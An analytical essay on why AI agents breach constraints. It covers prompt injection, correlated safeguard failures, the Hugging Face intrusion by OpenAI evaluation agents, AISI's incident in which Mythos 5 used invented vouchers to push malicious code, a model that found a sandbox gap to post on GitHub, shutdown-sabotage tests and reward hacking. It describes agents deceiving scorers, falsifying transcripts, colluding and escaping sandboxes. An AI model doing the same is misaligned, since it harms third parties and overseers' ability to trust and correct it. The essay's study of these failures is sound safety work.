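A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the resulting weakness by comparing it with SQL injection. In that older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text in a form the database always treats as data. A language model has no such separate channel. It predicts the next token from everything that came before, and nothing built into it separates instructions from quoted text.

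David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. He advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that a stranger can induce to use its powers on the stranger's behalf. In his example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and one applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve it. If the model approves the CV, it has processed the hidden text as part of the recruiter's request, rather than defied the recruiter.

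The bookings agent is open to the same abuse. Planted text could lead it to conclude that the company has authorised the deletion. P(*C* | *R*) may be close to 1, meaning that the agent nearly always complies with a constraint it recognises, but the attacker works entirely on *R*, by stopping the agent from recognising the constraint. Training the agent to be more obedient would not help, and it could make matters worse if the agent became readier to follow any text that sounded official. Chu traces every attack in the survey on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", where a principal is someone on whose behalf the agent acts. The bookings case fits this description because the agent treats a stranger's text as if it came from the company.

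Teaching an agent to distrust what it reads can make it ignore genuine notices, such as a banner identifying the live server, because they reach it in the same way as forged ones. An agent that ignored all such text would be harder to hijack but more likely to delete the wrong database. One option is to let text of unknown origin restrict what the agent may do but never expand it. A forged banner could then be a nuisance by making the agent stop work for no reason, but it could not grant permission to delete anything.

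That rule still relies on the model to apply it correctly. David C endorses a related rule that the surrounding software can enforce, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It says that while a model is processing material from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's message would then have no access to production that the stranger could exploit through the message.

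### Layers and the gaps they share

Since no single safeguard is wholly reliable, designers usually combine several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the common comparison to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The value of an extra safeguard therefore depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others.

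Suppose the bookings company has three layers of protection, and each misses 5% of bad actions. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss a bad action with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose each layer misses only 1%, but all three miss the same 1%. Together they let through 1 bad action in 100, which is 80 times as many as before, even though each layer alone misses only a fifth as many.

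A partial overlap does almost as much damage. In the earlier example, each of the three layers misses 5% of bad actions. If all three miss the same 1% and their other misses are independent, each layer misses about 4.04% of the remaining 99%. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³, or just over 1 in 100. Testing each layer on its own would still give a miss rate of 5%, and multiplying the three rates together would underestimate the chance that all three fail by a factor of about 80.

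These figures hold only for accidents. The rate of 1 in 100 depends on the mix of actions that the layers usually face, and an attacker chooses a different mix. An attacker who finds the shared gap can send every attempt through that 1% and will succeed almost every time.

Even independent layers may fail against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 8,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)ⁿ. This passes one half at about 5,500 attempts and reaches about 92% at 20,000. Such numbers are practical, since the automated attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* made more than 20,000 attacks. An attacker that learned from its failures would need fewer. However, the company can cut the attempts short. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it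 works, so a run of failed calls to tools or services can reveal them early.

It is hard to know how independent real layers are. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail once in ten times. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten times, which is worse than a single technique that fails once in a hundred. Dung and Mai then check seven methods of making models safe against seven conditions in which such methods can fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the methods share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the layers around an agent.

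A shared model is one likely reason for safeguards to have the same gaps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same kind of model writes, defends and tests software, the defender and the tester will tend to miss the flaws the builder introduced. A copy of the bookings agent's own model would likewise be a poor reviewer, since text that misled the agent might well mislead the copy too.

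*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends detection signals that work by different mechanisms, so that an attacker must evade all of them at once. This is sensible as long as the attack has to pass all of them. Chu offers a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system has no power to detect an attack confined to another. This is unsurprising, since the control receives no trace of the attack, but it is a useful reminder that adding layers doesn't necessarily give an attacker more controls to evade. For example, a system might filter customers' messages, scan downloaded software and review the agent's memory, but an attacker who uses a customer's message may have to get past only the filter.

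### Assuming the worst

One argument for designing safeguards only against adversaries is that adversaries are harder to stop than accidents. If no action available to a capable adversary gets past a safeguard, no mistaken action should either. Redwood Research reasons this way about AI models. It assumes, for instance, that all copies of a model can follow one coordinated strategy and can attack as rarely as once in 10,000 opportunities, because measures that work on those assumptions would also suffice if the assumptions were false. Anderson and Needham suggested more cautiously in 1995 that lessons from "Satan's computer", where an adversary causes the failures, may help with "Murphy's computer", where failures are accidental.

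For some safeguards, such as the withheld production password, the argument is right. Anderson and Needham's main lesson also carries over. They reviewed a series of protocols that had failed under attack and concluded that messages should state explicitly whom and what they concern. Requiring a destructive command to name its target database would also catch some honest mistakes.

However, the argument takes the mistaken agent's behaviour as given, and a safeguard can change that behaviour. Suppose the company gives its live server a meaningless name so that intruders won't know which machine to attack. The name may slow an intruder down, but it also makes mistakes more likely by hiding from a compliant agent that the server is live. Security engineers have distrusted secrecy for a different reason since the 1880s, when Auguste Kerckhoffs warned against relying on an attacker's ignorance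 of a design. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* questions this tradition's assumption that an attacker is certain to find any attack that exists. Secrecy may therefore have some value against real intruders, but a compliant agent still needs to know which server is live.

A barrier that gives no reason can have a similar effect. If a firewall drops a connection without explanation, neither an adversary nor a compliant agent learns much from the failure. The compliant agent may mistake the block for a fault it should fix, much as the PocketOS agent tried to fix a credential mismatch, and take another route that nobody has closed. It then leaves its scope even though the barrier worked as intended.

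Copty and colleagues provide some evidence that protection aimed at attacks can miss violations that involve no attacker. They had a detector sort 887 sample interactions, involving 35 different agents, into legitimate, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. On out-of-scope requests, the detector scored 8% when given the agent's raw configuration and 76% when given a structured profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks and limits. The low score does not mean that 92% of those requests would have got through, since a system could still have blocked any that the detector labelled abusive. It does suggest that recognising hostility is a different skill from recognising a request outside the agent's job.

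The profile made less difference where there was an attacker to detect. On more than 10,000 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an existing monitor that checks for hijacked goals would rate a bad run as more suspicious than a good one about 91% of the time. The profile-based detector would do so about 95% of the time. The two tests use different measures, so the gains are not directly comparable. In the first test, a language model wrote the samples to fit labels the researchers had already chosen, and real requests may be less clear-cut.

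Preparing for the worst case also uses effort that could have gone elsewhere. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, complains that this kind of thinking considers only half of the costs and benefits and replaces probability with imagination. He also urges engineers to imagine an intelligent enemy, which is compatible with his complaint because they can work out what an enemy could do and still estimate separately how likely anyone is to do it.

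*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) develops the objection for ordinary internet users. Most of the two billion people online come to no harm in a given year, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observed, so it can't be true that a defender must block every attack or lose. If it were true, blocking all but one attack would be worth nothing, and defenders would have no basis for deciding which to block first. A criminal who wants money needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its cost, and much of that cost lies in finding suitable victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to pay off, the criminal needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among the rest. Many technically possible attacks are therefore not worth carrying out.

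This reasoning is weaker for AI agents than it was for home computers, partly because it assumes that tailoring an attack takes a lot of money or effort, and the recent tests of prompt injection used language models to do the tailoring. It also assumes that attackers are criminals who want a profit, which leaves out vandals, states and a model with aims of its own. Herley accepts the worst-case assumption for high-assurance settings. But a company that can restore its bookings from last night's backup may well lose more to monthly careless deletions than to an attack that would take a skilled stranger weeks to prepare and earn them almost nothing.

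## Agents that recognise a constraint and carry on

An agent can recognise a limit and go past it while aiming only to finish the task. The bookings agent would do this if it knowingly deleted the live table to complete the update. Unlike someone who wants the data gone, it would have left the table alone if the update had gone smoothly.

Clear examples of agents knowingly violating a constraint are rarer than the headlines of 2026 suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real, but it seems not to have recognised that it lacked permission. The strongest evidence comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents wrote that they were going out of scope.

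### What the agents knew when they attacked Hugging Face

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task supplies software with a specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a flag. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only this flaw and would fail if it used another method. But in an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks, the agent cannot retrieve the flag with the specified flaw, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

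Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

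The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without using the specified flaw. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, but the agents spent days trying to deceive it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. The threat of disqualification kept the agents from cheating in the easy way, but it also gave them a reason to break into another company's systems.

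In this respect the agents resembled the cryptographers' covert party, which cheats if it expects to get away with it. They also knew that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

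One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, described this as malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Another had acquired a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's running machines. It chose not to do so on ethical grounds, but kept using the access it had stolen. Agents respected a limit on approaching people somewhat better. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked for consent on the message board. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person into helping an attack, and the first dropped the idea.

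Almost none of the agents considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six that did, but none that went on to tell anyone. One dismissed the idea because reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify.

Wijk and colleagues did not count how many agents recognised the limit. They based their finding that agents often did so on a scan of 10 to 30 transcripts and quotations from several runs. Still, a rough calculation suggests that recognising the limit did little to restrain these agents. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Suppose, generously, that the remaining 53 or so all held back because they recognised the limit, and that only half of the 480 who joined had recognised it. Then P(*C* | *R*), the chance that an agent complies with a constraint it recognises, would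 be 53/(53 + 240), or about 18%, whereas it should be close to 100% for a compliant agent.

The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days on site, over three visits. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked, and they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Its analysis may therefore have been too charitable about the agents' motives. The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, although all the falsified entries the researchers found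 were small, obvious tests.

The researchers also could not establish what would have stopped the agents. They could not query the internal model, so they could not replay its runs with one condition changed, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. They could establish what many agents wrote before they acted, which is better evidence than an admission afterwards.

### What the UK institute had told its agents

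Later that month, agents in a cybersecurity exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also acted against real targets. It is less clear that these agents broke a rule they had recognised. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

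AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. The access let them download tools and made the test reflect what a human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber requests. It had not specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid social engineering, which matters most for the question of whether they recognised a limit. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI acknowledged in its technical report that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what was off limits online. AISI explains that the need for such instructions had not previously been clear with models trained to behave well.

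The exercise had an intended scope, but in some runs AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, and the agent came to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond that scope. This belief was false, but the agent had no easy way to find out.

An agent may recognise a rule that nobody has written down, such as a rule against deceiving strangers. There is some evidence that Mythos 5 did. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it recognised that people would object. But it may have thought those people were characters in the exercise. In an extract from the technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI describes its evidence on this point as mixed. The model also appears to have wrongly believed that the software project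 was connected with its task. Its treatment of individual people was arguably worse than anything in the Hugging Face attack, but the case that it knowingly broke a rule is weaker.

### A result posted to GitHub

OpenAI had seen a smaller version of the problem during internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a test in which the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Restrictions in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, should have prevented this,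 but after an hour the model found a weakness in them and posted the result on GitHub.

Two instructions conflicted, and the model may have given the contest's instruction more authority than OpenAI's. It may also have lost track of the instruction about Slack, because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. In either case, the model might not have recognised that the Slack rule still applied. The sandbox was a separate constraint, and the model spent an hour looking for a gap in it, so it had at least noticed that restriction. It is harder to tell whether the model also understood that OpenAI wanted the restriction to hold, since OpenAI doesn't quote the model's reasoning.

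Another of OpenAI's examples is a clearer case of a knowing violation. An automated security check blocked the model while it was trying to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. The model got round the check, and both its reasoning and its comments to the user explained that it was doing so.

Earlier models had given up on the GitHub posting. OpenAI says this was because they were less persistent and failed to find a weakness, so the fact that they stayed in the sandbox is little evidence of whether they would have stayed had they been able to get out. The consequences of the posting were mild but hard to undo. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

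### Why an agent might carry on

*Task pressure* is the simplest explanation: the agent accepts the rule but gives more weight to finishing. If so, violations should be concentrated where agents have no permitted way to finish, and should be much rarer when tasks are solvable or agents have an accepted way to report that a task is impossible. The Hugging Face agents fit this fairly well, since they usually started looking for ways to cheat because their task was impossible. However, not every agent with an impossible task used the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and 30% had impossible tasks, at most a fifth of those 6,000 could have been among the 1,200 agents on the board. The investigators concentrated on agents that used the board, so their report does not establish what the others did, and some may have cheated alone.

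Task pressure explains the other incidents less well. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. The GitHub model could have reported its result on Slack, although it would then not have followed the contest's instructions.

An agent may also *read the rule as part of the puzzle*, an obstacle that the test-setter wants it to overcome. This is an easy mistake in a hacking test, where the task is to get past restrictions. An agent that makes it can be expected to describe its action as allowed, and to stop once the operator makes clear that the rule is not part of the puzzle. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes went outside the scope of a hacking task or broke a stated rule. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less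 than half of the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. But AISI also saw models consider beforehand whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead.

The Hugging Face agents did not think anyone wanted them to attack the company, but they may have made a subtler version of the same mistake about the rule on using the specified flaw. The instructions attached a penalty to other methods, and in much of their reasoning the agents treated the rule as a matter of what the scorer would detect. An agent that reads a rule this way will obey it when it expects to be caught and look for a way to avoid detection when it can't pass otherwise. If this explanation is right, stating the rule as a prohibition that applies regardless of the score should work better than threatening a fail mark.

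*Deference to other agents* predicts that contact with peers will change what an agent does, and that a peer's objection will restrain it as readily as a peer's request will persuade it to take part. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% once one agent had confirmed that an attack could work, but that could simply reflect the better prospects of success. The dropped email is stronger evidence, because the agent that dropped it had already set aside its operator's limits but accepted a veto from another agent.

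Some agents also ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to gather information for the others. One reasoned that it should "obey collective". An agent that cared only about its own task would have had little reason to do this, although many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves and had nothing left to lose. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions from someone with authority over them.

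Deference was probably not the main motive for most of the agents that joined. An automated analysis of 100 agents that entered the attack in its busiest hour classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as directly assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help peers. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. Deference also cannot explain why the first agent set up the board, since it had no peers there to follow yet.

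*Training that rewarded results* would explain where these dispositions came from, so it may be true alongside any of the other explanations. If training rewards a model for the final result however it gets there, the model may learn to put the task ahead of rules or to treat them as conditions for scoring. If so, the rate of violations should depend on how developers trained each model, and different training should lower it. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal. But newer models are not necessarily safer. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

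The July incident at AISI also suggests differences between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The difference is therefore less certain than the percentages suggest.

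OpenAI has some evidence that retraining helps. When it trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, the model followed them through longer runs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, interprets the GitHub posting as the model extending its persistence to the sandbox's limits. This is plausible given how earlier models behaved, but neither he nor OpenAI identifies which rewards produced the behaviour.

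If *hostility to oversight* were the explanation, agents should also misbehave in ways that don't help with the task. They should hide from people as well as from scorers, and weaken monitoring even where it isn't in the way. The three incidents show little sign of this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, mostly when a check blocked their next step, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. When agents wrote about falsifying their records, they always aimed to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI's model told its user what it was doing. At AISI, the agents did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems.

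The evidence against hostility is weaker than it looks. A hostile agent would have good reason to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and the model that searched the transcripts for such intentions was one of the attackers. The agents' failure to alert anyone does not show that they were hostile, because an indifferent agent would also have stayed silent. Hostility remains possible, but the known facts can be explained without it.

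In the Hugging Face attack, impossible tasks probably started the search, and the agents' readiness to work together spread it. Their persistence probably came in part from training, but measuring how much each factor mattered would require controlled tests that vary them separately.

### Genies and takeovers

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what to call the behavior. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish literally and ignores what the wisher meant. He concluded from the exact prompt, which AISI had published, that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He seems to be largely right about the written rules. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters started attacking real targets.

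In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had a rule that covered their case and acknowledged that they were going outside it. A genie, by comparison, exploits whatever the wish leaves out. People who treat every such incident as a loophole will expect better drafting of the rules to solve the problem. That might well have helped at AISI, but it is a doubtful remedy for an agent that has already understood the rule.

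"Rogue" suggests rebellion, and there is little evidence of that. Scientific American uses the word in its headline *AI agents went rogue again*, but the article reports a narrower claim by AISI, which called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI uses the terms "unsanctioned" and "cheating", the latter without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new products, but the independent investigation makes this hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack.

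Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal commentary after the report came out. She compared the attack with the typical publicly known case of six months earlier, in which a single agent altered a test or looked up an answer to pass. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from such a case to a full AI takeover. She argued that another increase of similar size in the agents' numbers, cooperation and ambition could lead them to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and she expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months. They might then compromise the monitoring and draw in newer models, while the company, and eventually governments, came to depend on them.

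No agreed scale can place an incident halfway to a takeover, so the comparison is best read as an expression of alarm. The forecast also depends on agents acquiring an aim that outlasts their tasks, whereas those in July were mostly trying to pass. Cotra accepts that they were not trying hard to be stealthy, but argues that they could easily have been stealthier if they had set out to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The investigation gives some support to her argument about ability, since the agents kept projects going after individual runs ended, and the agent that founded the board handed its notes to a successor with the same task. The investigation gives much less support to the expectation that future agents will want to use those abilities against their overseers.

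### Whether motive matters to a defender

Once an agent is looking for a way round a barrier, its motive has little effect on whether the barrier holds, because a gap is as useful for getting a pass mark as for doing damage. The agents on the message board also had several of an adversary's advantages, since they made many attempts, learned from failures and shared what they found.

A company that tested its barrier against one well-meaning agent at a time would badly underestimate the risk from agents that share what they find. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Typically only one or two agents could use the gap if they cannot communicate, but all 1,200 could if they share a message board. AISI concluded from its own incident that "good containment should not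 depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", which is sound advice whatever the model's reasons for testing them.

Motive matters much more to whether agents begin the search, and whether they begin it again after a repair. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the system, which also erased an earlier unsanctioned message board. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. About 20 hours after the first runs in the investigators' data began, new agents were again communicating without permission. They had no messages from the old board to guide them, but many still had impossible tasks, and they still shared a system where they could find one another. If task pressure was an important cause, removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the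 reason to search, which replacing the system did not do.

An agent's goals also affect how it responds to being shut out. Hugging Face revoked the attacking agents' access on 13 July, after many of them had already stopped running. Some of the remaining agents took the failures for a temporary fault and decided to wait, while another told the board that the access no longer worked. Explaining the refusal might have stopped an agent that would accept a veto from somebody with authority, but the same explanation could help a determined opponent choose what to try next. The agents respected one another's vetoes, but the investigation contains no example of a clear order from a human, so it doesn't show whether one would have stopped them too.

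Agents can undermine human oversight even when they are not hostile to humans. The agents that falsified entries in their transcripts did so to convince an automated scorer, but the false entries also appeared in the records that human investigators later read. A defender who relied on the agents' lack of hostility would have trusted those records too much.

Defenders seldom have time to work out the motive during an attack, and often have no reliable way to do so. The motive is still worth establishing afterwards. If the bookings company finds that its agent knowingly deleted the table because it saw no other way to finish the update, the company should withhold the production password and also give the agent a permitted way to hand the job back unfinished.

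## Testing whether a clearer constraint changes what a model does

An experiment could show the bookings company more about why its agent deleted the table than rereading the log would. The company can put the agent in the same position many times, change only how clearly the instructions state the rule, and count how often the agent breaks it. If a clearer rule makes violations much rarer, most of them depended on the wording. If it makes little difference, the company should look for another cause.

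### The arithmetic of a clearer rule

Suppose the company builds a test version of its systems with invented customers. The agent has to repair a failed update in staging, and the quickest way is to delete a table on bookings-live, a server that stands in for production. In 200 runs, the company tells the agent to take care with live systems. In another 200, it tells the agent not to change anything on bookings-live, even if the agent cannot finish the update otherwise. The task, the tools and the available shortcut are the same in both groups.

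The agent deletes the table in 80 of the first 200 runs and in 20 of the second, so the violation rate falls from 40% to 10%. If *V*₀ is the rate under the vague wording and *V*₁ the rate under the clear one, the share of violations that clarity removed is

(*V*₀ − *V*₁) / *V*₀ = (40 − 10) / 40 = 75%.

The violations that remain, in 10% of runs, must have another cause, such as pressure to finish the task. Chance could have moved either rate somewhat. With 20 violations in 200 runs, the true rate under the clear wording is probably between about 7% and 15%, so the company can be confident that the clearer wording helped but didn't solve the problem.

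An agent that understood what the company wanted but exploited the loose wording would also stop once the loophole closed, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of the deletions were honest mistakes. To tell the two apart, the company could run a third group whose instructions explain that live bookings matter more than the update but don't forbid anything. An agent that had misjudged the company's wishes should then leave the table alone, while one that follows only the letter of its instructions would have no new reason to.

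The clear wording in this example also makes three changes at once, because it names the server, turns a caution into a prohibition and ranks the rule above the task. An agent that didn't know which server was live needed the name, while one that knew but thought the update was more important needed the ranking. To find out which change helped, the company would have to add them one at a time and keep the message's length and position constant. The published experiments vary different parts of the wording, which is one reason their results can look inconsistent.

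### Models that were told to allow a shutdown

The best-known experiments of this kind, from 2025, tested whether models let people shut them down. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut down their machine. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when Palisade had warned it in the instructions that a shutdown message might appear and told it to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often.

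In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda set up a similar test to find out why. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request tasks one by one and submit all its answers at the end. The third task came with a message that the next request would shut the machine down, so complying meant losing the chance to submit anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's next action was that request, and they ran each version 1,000 times.

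| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Gemini complied in only 7% of runs, but many of the other 93% counted as non-compliance because it tried to submit its answers early or save its results, not because it sabotaged the shutdown. No one had yet given it a rule to break, either. The fairer comparison is between the second and third versions, where non-compliance fell from 16% to zero. The 16% included runs in which Gemini only looked through the files, as well as runs in which it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's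 permission to run.

The third version also told Gemini to keep requesting tasks, because the researchers had noticed that it sometimes took no action when it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16% may have been mistaken attempts to comply, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of telling Gemini what mattered most from the effect of telling it what to do.

Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. Gemini had been told to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. Its reasoning supports this conclusion, because whenever it failed to comply after the warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. It didn't resist when threatened with being wiped and replaced, or when shut down after the work was done. If it had valued its own survival, the threat should have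 made it resist, and the later shutdown might have too. The same clear wordings also eliminated resistance in o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini over 500 runs. These results don't prove that the rate is zero, since it could still be as high as about 0.3% after no resistance in 1,000 runs, and about 0.6% after none in 500.

The researchers used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it failed to comply. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of those runs without the advance warning and 89% with it. Per 1,000 runs, the warning reduced non-compliance without this suspicion from about 623 to 18, but non-compliance with it only from about 307 to 142. A model can wonder about something without acting on it, so these figures don't prove that the suspicion caused the remaining resistance. They do suggest that a model given a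 plain order to comply can still wonder whether the order is a trick.

Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer wordings, with less success. One said that the model "MUST" allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. Another added, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Palisade found that these wordings reduced resistance, but that OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the script. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its own version of the test, they also worked less well than Google DeepMind's own, so the different results were not simply due to different software.

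Google DeepMind took this as further evidence that models are highly sensitive to wording. That is fair, but it uses the word "ambiguity" too broadly, because a person would find nothing ambiguous about the order of priority in Palisade's strongest wording. The models may have needed to be told what complying involved, which only Google DeepMind's wording spelled out. That could explain why a model hesitates or does nothing, but it doesn't explain well why one disables the script, since a model doesn't need detailed directions to leave a script alone.

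Palisade's larger paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly the instructions told them not to, and on where the instruction appeared. The models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message, which is the reverse of what most developers would expect. If researchers reword a rule and move it in the same test, they could easily attribute the result to the wrong change.

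The models also differed widely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future models will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's trials support the first claim but provide little evidence for the second, since the only thing at stake for the model was a set of maths problems.

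Palisade's researchers have said that they never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and that a drive to complete tasks explains much of it, so the two teams largely agree on motive. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the models had still recognised that staying on would help them reach their goal, and had only given explicit instructions more weight. On this view, the clearer wording fixed one case without changing the underlying reasoning. A co-author replied that explaining the results required only a narrow version of this reasoning, about one task and one shutdown, and that they gave no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that this narrow reasoning was what worried him, because a more capable model would apply it more widely.

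The wording experiment cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect a clear rule to work. They disagree about situations that no rule anticipates, such as when a model could avoid a shutdown in a way its instructions don't mention. To make progress, researchers would have to clearly forbid one way of resisting, leave another available but unmentioned, and see whether models switch to it.

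### Models that were told not to cheat

In the shutdown tests, there was reasonable doubt about which instruction took priority. There is less doubt when a model cheats on a programming task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or interfering with the task set-up. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. When METR asked the models about such strategies, their answers disavowed the strategies and correctly identified them as something users would not want. METR therefore rejected the explanation that the models had been unable to understand the request.

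If that is right, a rule against cheating adds little information, and we should expect it to change behaviour less than a rule that resolves a real uncertainty. But noticing in the middle of a long task that a promising shortcut is cheating is harder than answering a direct question about cheating, so a model could answer correctly every time and still fail to recognise what it was doing. METR's questions show that the models had the relevant knowledge, but finding out whether they used it would require replaying the tasks with a reminder added.

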